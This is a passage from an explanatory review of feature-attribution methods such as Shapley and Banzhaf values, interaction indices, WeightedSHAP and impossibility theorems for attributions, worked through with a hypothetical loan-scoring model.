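Reporting interactions separately does not avoid the choice of removal game. Il Idrissi and colleagues consider the model $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ with two correlated features that each average zero and have a variance of 1. With a correlation of 0.5 and an input of (1, 1), the prediction is 3 and the terms are:

| Replacement for a missing feature | Each feature alone | Interaction | Sum |
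|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Average over the data, without matching | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Average over matching data | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 |

The interaction even changes sign, although the model has not changed. Bordt and von Luxburg show that this is general, since removal games of the usual kind correspond one-to-one with ways of writing the model as a sum of terms. Their recovery theorem requires independent features for averaging with matching, but not for averaging without it. Il Idrissi and colleagues favour newer removal games that correct for correlation and give terms closer to the model's formula.

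Whether an effect counts as an interaction also depends on the choice of features. Kumar and colleagues describe a data set in which one feature is the product of two others. If the loan model took the product IHC as a fifth input, the model would be additive and the joint 12 would become a single-feature effect. Its removal game would also include impossible applications, in which income, history and collateral are all present but their product is missing.

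### One number per feature, with a warning

Another approach keeps the Shapley values and adds a measure of what they leave out. *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) treats the values as a projection of the game, like the shadow of a solid object on a flat surface. The residual measures the part of the game that the projection loses.

This is useful for the two lenders, whose Shapley values are identical. The values fully describe the second lender's additive rule but hide the joint effect in the original model. A reader told how much each number leaves out would know to trust the 6 for account age as a description of its effect and to look further into the 4 for collateral.

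*Shapley Residuals* presents the measure as a warning against overestimating what Shapley values reveal about a model. The measure is much shorter than a list of interactions, but it does not show the lender which features collateral interacts with. Finding collateral's joint term with income and history still requires more runs of the model.

### Finding and reading interactions in practice

Early applications to language models show what pairs can add to an explanation. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* examined a hundred sentences from film reviews and found that an interaction in the phrase "won't be disappointed" made up 78% of the total change in the score. Tsai and colleagues explained the predictions of BERT, a language model, on short reviews. The words "never" and "forgot" each counted against a positive prediction, but their interaction was +0.82. These are selected examples,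 so they do not show how often pairs improve an explanation.

Computation is a serious constraint. To reach the same average error on 15-word reviews, Faith-Shap's pairwise interactions took 887 model runs, compared with 2,781 for Shapley-Taylor and 3,960 for the Shapley interaction index. On marketing data with 17 features, the figures were 894, 7,368 and 10,422. The comparison is approximate because the methods estimated different quantities, so the same error can be large for one and small for another.

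Longer inputs require a way to narrow the search, because a prompt of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs of words. For its text models, *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* first used Integrated Gradients to choose a few influential words and then looked for interactions only among those. This can miss important features, because interactions with opposite signs may cancel and leave a feature with an attribution of zero.

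It's also unclear how well people can use the results. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2020 that there was little evidence that mathematically justified explanations help people understand a model's decisions. Their method lets the analyst choose the order to suit the audience, but they did not test it on readers. A direct test could show one group the Shapley values of 14, 24, 4 and 6 and another the terms 10, 20, 6 and a joint 12, then ask both what the score would be without collateral. The second group should do better on this example, but its advantage might disappear with a list of 435 pairs.

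### Whether the splitting problem has gone

An order-3 explanation of the loan score fully resolves the objection to dividing joint effects, because it reports each joint effect undivided. Its terms still sum exactly to the score, and they correctly predict the effect of removing any set of features. The same is true for any model whose interactions involve no more features than the reported order, once the removal game is fixed.

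The objection applies again when a model has larger interactions. The earlier proof about shares also covers sets of features, so if the sum is exact for every game, the shares of each larger term must total one. At order 2, Shapley-Taylor gives a third of the loan's joint term to each pair, while Faith-Shap gives half to each pair and minus a sixth to each feature. The model determines neither split, and the extra principle behind each method is easier to dispute than symmetry was for single features.

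Reporting interactions separately still reduces the problem. The effects of single features are no longer mixed with those of pairs, and the predicted fall from removing collateral improves from 4 points to 8 or 10. How much a higher order helps depends on the model. If the model has a ten-feature term, splitting it among 45 pairs is little more informative than splitting it among the ten features.

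A lender could also leave the remainder undivided. An order-2 explanation would then report 10, 20 and 6, zeros for collateral and every pair, and 12 points from "larger interactions". With 30 features this takes 467 runs of the model: one for the baseline, 30 for single features, 435 for pairs and one for the full input. The sum is exact and every reported term is correct, but the remainder is not attributed to any features. It can also be misleadingly small, because interactions of 12 and −12 would add up to zero. Comparing the explanation's predictions with the model's output for a few feature sets of intermediate size could reveal such cancellation.

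## Tests of whether dropping the exact sum improves attributions

An analyst can keep one number per feature and give up the exact sum, instead of adding interactions to the explanation. Four studies offer evidence on whether this improves attributions. They examine how well a ranking of features recovers a prediction, how much Banzhaf and Shapley values differ in practice, how errors in the model's outputs affect attributions, and whether attributions can show the effects of small changes. The studies were first released between 2021 and 2023, and their experiments used simulated data, tree models and small neural networks.

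### Choosing the weights to suit the prediction

Shapley values give equal weight to every size of set that a feature can join, but Kwon and Zou (2022) argue that some sizes are more informative about a prediction and should count for more. Their method, WeightedSHAP, tries several semivalues and keeps the one that scores best on a measure the analyst chooses.

Their main score is the prediction-recovery error. To calculate it, they rank the features by the absolute size of their attributions and reveal them one at a time, largest first. After each step they measure how far the expected output still is from the actual prediction, and then they add up these distances:

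$$\text{error} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \big|f(x) - E[f(X) \mid \text{the } k \text{ top-ranked features}]\big|$$

For the loan applicant, Shapley values rank history first, followed by income, account age and collateral. Revealing the features in that order, with baseline values in place of those not yet revealed, gives distances of 28, 18, 12 and 0, for an error of 58. Occlusion ranks collateral above account age, which reduces the third distance to 6 and the error to 52.

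Kwon and Zou's main simulation has 100 features, with a correlation of 0.6 between every pair. Only the first 20 directly affect the outcome. The researchers trained a linear model and explained its predictions for 100 new cases:

| | Shapley values | Leave-one-out | WeightedSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-recovery error | 1.65 | 1.49 | 0.77 |
| Error in estimating the attributions | 6.16 | 9.23 | 7.90 |

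Leave-one-out is occlusion, here with averaging over matching data. In this simulation, a feature's effect when added last is the most informative about the prediction but the hardest to estimate. Kwon and Zou argue that combining effects from several set sizes keeps much of the information and reduces the noise.

They also tested boosted trees on real data, measuring how well the model predicted actual outcomes as they revealed more features. On the airfoil data set, WeightedSHAP's ranking reached a mean squared error of 0.53 with 10 features, which the Shapley ranking never reached. On the fraud data set, WeightedSHAP's ranking reached an AUC of 0.995 with 14 features, and the Shapley ranking always stayed below that. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a random fraudulent case a higher score than a random legitimate one.)

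### A score that ignores the sum

Kwon and Zou consider efficiency inessential because multiplying every Shapley value by the same positive number changes their sum but not their ranking. This shows that ranking features doesn't require an exact sum, but not that an exact sum does harm.

Multiplying the loan applicant's occlusion attributions by 48/72 makes them sum to the output gap but leaves their prediction-recovery error at 52. Reversing the sign of every attribution would not change the error either, because the ranking uses absolute sizes. Since neither change affects the error, it can't show whether the sum matters.

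Efficiency restricts the ranking when combined with the other axioms, because the Shapley value is the only semivalue with an exact sum. But an analyst could keep efficiency and give up symmetry. If collateral received 60% of the 12 joint points, and income and history 20% each, the attributions would be 12.4 for income, 22.4 for history, 7.2 for collateral and 6 for account age. These attributions sum to 48 and produce the same ranking as occlusion, with the same error of 52.

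The comparison also favours WeightedSHAP. For each prediction, the method selects the weighting with the lowest prediction-recovery error. Shapley weights are among its options, so it can never score worse than Shapley values on that measure. Kwon and Zou say they used 13 weightings, but the appendix to *WeightedSHAP* lists 12. In tests with two other scores, they chose the weights again to suit each score.

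Some of the improvement may therefore come from picking the best of about a dozen rankings for each case. Leave-one-out, which also lacks an exact sum but uses fixed weights, reduced the error only from 1.65 to 1.49. In a fairer test, the analyst would choose one weighting on some cases and score it on others. The test could also let the analyst choose, for each prediction, among a dozen rules that keep the exact sum.

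Choosing weights separately for each prediction also breaks linearity. Any fixed weighting satisfies linearity, but under this procedure two models may get different weights, and their attributions then no longer add up to those of the combined model. The experiment therefore drops linearity as well as the exact sum.

Whether the score measures influence is also debatable. One of Kwon and Zou's examples is the model $1.5x_1 + x_2$, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. At $x_1 = -1$ and $x_2 = 2$, the prediction is 0.5. The expected output is −2.1 given only $x_1$ and 3.8 given only $x_2$. The Shapley values are −2.7 and 3.2, so they rank $x_2$ first, but the score ranks $x_1$ first because −2.1 is closer to 0.5. Yet the expected output given neither feature is 0, which is closer than both.

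Using Banzhaf values, which need not sum exactly to the prediction, would not change this ranking, because they are identical to Shapley values when there are only two features. Leave-one-out always gets the best possible score with two features, because each feature's attribution equals the error that remains when only the other feature is known.

Kwon and Zou also tripled the number of features in the real data sets by adding columns that were correlated with the original features but had no direct connection to the outcome. They say that this and other preparation did not affect their main result. They show handwritten digits on which WeightedSHAP highlights strokes that Shapley values miss, but they selected images where the two methods' scores differed a lot. They acknowledge that researchers have no agreed score for attributions and that different users may need different scores.

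Strong correlations between features make them hard to rank by importance, whether or not the attributions sum exactly to the prediction. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports a machine-checked proof that no ranking of collinear features can have three desirable properties at once, two of which are faithfulness and stability.

### How often Banzhaf and Shapley values disagree

If the exact sum distorted rankings badly, Banzhaf values should often rank features differently from Shapley values. Karczmarz and colleagues tested this on four data sets, training a boosted set of trees and a single, usually much deeper tree on each. For each prediction, they counted how many swaps would turn one method's ranking of the ten most important features into the other's. The averages were:

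| Data set | Depth of boosted trees | Swaps | Depth of single tree | Swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 6 | 1.05 | 10 | 1.73 |
| NHANES health survey | 4 | 0.34 | 40 | 4.33 |
| Health insurance | 4 | 0.73 | 60 | 6.79 |
| Flight delays | 10 | 3.08 | 100 | 6.39 |

For boosted trees, the rankings differed by about one swap or less on three data sets. The rankings for single trees often differed by much more. Two random orders of the same ten features differ by about seven swaps on average. But moving one feature from tenth place to first takes nine swaps, so a high count can come from a few features with nearly equal attributions.

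Depth might matter because the two methods differ only on interactions among three or more features. A tree of depth 4 can combine at most four features along one path, while a much deeper tree can combine many more. The data sets also vary in size and number of features, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

When Karczmarz and colleagues averaged the absolute attributions over a whole data set, the two methods' charts looked the same for three of the boosted models. They also prove that these averages must agree in an idealised case where all features are 0 or 1, every combination is equally common, and each feature always moves the output in the same direction. The proof covers every method that takes a weighted average of marginal contributions.

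The loan model satisfies these conditions if all 16 combinations of features are equally common. Collateral's absolute attribution, averaged over the 16 applicants, is 1.5 points with Shapley values, Banzhaf values or occlusion. Methods that agree on this average can still disagree about individual applicants. For the applicant with every feature present, collateral's absolute attribution is 3.5 points with Shapley values, 3.375 with Banzhaf values and 6 with occlusion.

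Banzhaf values are also faster to compute. Shapley weights depend on how many features are present, so an algorithm must keep a separate total for each set size as it moves through a tree, while Banzhaf values need only one total. With $T$ trees, at most $L$ leaves per tree and depth $D$, the original Shapley algorithm takes time proportional to $TLD^2$, plus the number of features. Karczmarz and colleagues reduced this to $TLD$ for Shapley values and $TL$ for Banzhaf values, and report speedups of up to about tenfold.

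This advantage depends on the removal game. The algorithms above use the number of training cases in each branch to estimate the output when features are missing. SHAP's other tree algorithm uses a sample of reference inputs instead, and its theoretical running time is the same for Shapley and Banzhaf values. For models without a tree structure, analysts usually have to estimate both by sampling. Liu and colleagues found that their Kernel Banzhaf estimator was more accurate than earlier Banzhaf estimators on eight data sets, but this doesn't show whether Banzhaf values explain predictions better.

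Rounding also affected Shapley values more than Banzhaf values. Karczmarz and colleagues built an artificial tree with known attributions, and at a depth of about 50, rounding errors overwhelmed the Shapley results while errors in the Banzhaf values remained negligible. Even for the NHANES model with trees of depth 4, different implementations of Shapley values ranked the top ten features differently. These problems come from particular algorithms rather than directly from requiring an exact sum, and better code might reduce them.

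Based on these results, a lender who needs only a ranking from shallow boosted trees loses little by using Banzhaf values and may save time. But if the rankings are nearly the same, dropping the exact sum hasn't improved them much, and a lender who wants attributions that add up can keep Shapley values with little effect on the ranking. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues repeated that the two methods often give similar rankings, but they cited earlier work rather than testing the claim again.

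### How errors in the outputs affect attributions

Rankings may be similar even if one method is more sensitive to errors. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, compare methods by how far the attributions can move when the outputs in the removal game change. They measure the size of a change by squaring its components, adding them and taking the square root. Each method then has a factor that limits the change in the attributions relative to the change in the outputs:

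| Method | Largest factor for $n$ features | With 10 features |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf values | $1/2^{n/2-1}$ | 0.06 |
| Shapley values | $\sqrt{2/n}$ | 0.45 |
| One fixed order of features | $\sqrt{2 + 2\cos(\pi/(n+1))}$ | 1.98 |
| Leave-one-out | $\sqrt{n+1}$ | 3.3 |

A smaller factor means greater robustness. Lin and colleagues first consider methods that satisfy symmetry and keep each attribution between the feature's smallest and largest marginal contributions. Banzhaf values are the most robust of these and leave-one-out is the least. When they replace symmetry with efficiency, the factor for ten features lies between 0.45, which Shapley values achieve, and 1.98. Efficiency therefore rules out both the least and the most robust methods in the first group.

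Efficiency limits how robust attributions can be. Suppose the output for the full input is 1 point too high and the baseline output is 1 point too low. Together these errors have size $\sqrt{2}$, and they make the gap between the outputs 2 points too large. Efficient attributions must sum to this gap, so their total also rises by 2 points. The smallest change that does this adds $2/n$ to each of the $n$ attributions, which is a change of size $2/\sqrt{n}$. Dividing this by $\sqrt{2}$ gives $\sqrt{2/n}$, the factor for Shapley values.

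Attributions that are less sensitive to errors are also less sensitive to real changes. Suppose the loan applicant's full score is 656 instead of 648, and every other output is the same. Each Banzhaf value rises by 1 point, each Shapley value by 2 and each occlusion attribution by 8. If 656 is a mistake, it distorts the Banzhaf values least. But if the lender really has added an 8-point bonus for having all four features, the Banzhaf values include only 4 of those points in total, while the Shapley values include all 8.

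The ranking of methods also depends on how one measures the change in the outputs. Lin and colleagues' main theorems limit the largest error in any single output rather than all the errors combined. With this measure, Banzhaf values, Shapley values and leave-one-out all have the same upper bound, $2\sqrt{n}$, which is about 6.3 with ten features.

The three methods can differ in robustness despite sharing a bound, because not all of them reach it. Leave-one-out reaches the bound when the full output is 1 point too high and each output with one feature missing is 1 point too low. All ten attributions then rise by 2 points, a change of size 6.3. For Banzhaf values, the factor in the table implies a much lower limit of 2, because if all $2^{10}$ outputs are wrong by at most 1 point, the combined error is at most 32, and 32 × 0.0625 = 2.

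Lin and colleagues' experiments support training networks with weight decay, which discourages large weights. Networks trained this way gave more stable Shapley values when the input changed slightly. The researchers describe their theoretical bounds as conservative, and in practice changing the model may matter more than choosing between Banzhaf and Shapley values.

They also randomised the networks' learned weights as a sanity check. On wine-quality data, attributions based on removing features changed faster than those from Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both guarantee an exact sum, so the sum alone does not determine how a method performs on this test.

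### When attributions cannot show the effect of a small change

An applicant may want to know whether a slightly higher income would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves that methods whose attributions sum exactly to the model's prediction can fail completely at such questions.

A simple example shows the problem. Suppose a lender's score depends only on income, the baseline income is $20,000 and the applicant earns $40,000. Two possible models both give 600 points at the baseline and 610 to the applicant:

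- The first adds half a point for every extra $1,000, so a raise to $42,000 would increase the score to 611.
- The second adds one point per $1,000 up to $35,000 and then subtracts one point per $1,000, so the same raise would reduce the score to 608.

Efficiency requires income to get 10 points in both models, because nothing else affects the score. The applicant therefore cannot tell from the attribution whether the raise would help.

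The theorem generalizes this to any method that satisfies efficiency and a limited form of linearity. This form of linearity requires that, if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both conditions.

The other assumptions concern the data and the model:

- The feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and at least some of the baseline data lies outside the range of small changes under study.
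- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain models that behave in any way of interest near the input and follow straight lines farther away. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this condition.

Under these assumptions, someone can give the attribution any desired value by changing the model far from the input, without changing how the model behaves nearby. A user who sees only the attributions therefore can't distinguish some models that rise near the input from others that fall. If the user is guaranteed to recognise a rising model with probability $p$, the guaranteed probability for a falling model is at most $1-p$. Tossing a coin reaches this limit, with a probability of 0.5 for each.

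The exact sum matters in the proof because it ties the attribution to the model's output at a distant baseline. But dropping it does not necessarily avoid the problem. The two income models have no interactions, so Banzhaf values and occlusion also give income 10 points in both. The proof works with models of this kind, so it also applies to Banzhaf values and to occlusion with baseline values. Bilodeau and colleagues name both the exact sum and the reliance on a baseline as causes.

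The gradient, or slope at the input, avoids the problem for small enough changes. In the example, it is positive for the first model and negative for the second. It doesn't use a baseline, but its values generally don't sum to the output gap. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a related result by Srinivas and Fleuret about models made of straight-line pieces. Attributions that depend only on the model's weights stay the same as an input moves along one piece. The output changes along the piece, so the attributions' sum can't keep matching the output.

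A guarantee for every model is a demanding standard, since real training may rarely produce the models for which it fails. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied average performance. For the simple family of curves $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn at random, the sign of an exact-sum attribution differed from the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time.

They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test cases per network, they changed one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They asked whether increasing the feature raised the output more than decreasing it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. Using SHAP or Integrated Gradients to answer these questions was close to random guessing in almost every comparison. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies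 of the input, sometimes did much better on tables. On images, all the methods were close to guessing.

For the first question, the researchers treated a high attribution as a sign that increasing the feature would raise the output, as they say some published applications do. This reading is questionable. A feature can have a negative attribution because it is below its baseline, and increasing it would then raise the output. The applicant who scored 626, for example, has an income attribution of −16 compared with the successful loan applicant, although a higher income would raise the score.

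This may help explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum instead of its average. No value in the data is below the minimum, so with that baseline a linear model's attribution has the same sign as the slope. The theorem does not depend on this reading, because it covers every way of drawing a conclusion from the attributions. The experiment also left out Banzhaf values and occlusion, so it doesn't show what happens when only the exact sum is dropped.

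These results give strong reason not to treat a zero attribution as proof that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded from Shapley values near zero that some eligibility rules had no effect on the overall survival comparison. It is safer to test directly how the output changes when the feature does. If a model's output cannot change faster than its input, Bilodeau and colleagues' formula implies that five random trials have a 92% chance of detecting a 0.01 change in output when one feature varies by up to 0.05. For ten features varying together, they estimate that a similar test needs roughly 20,000 runs.
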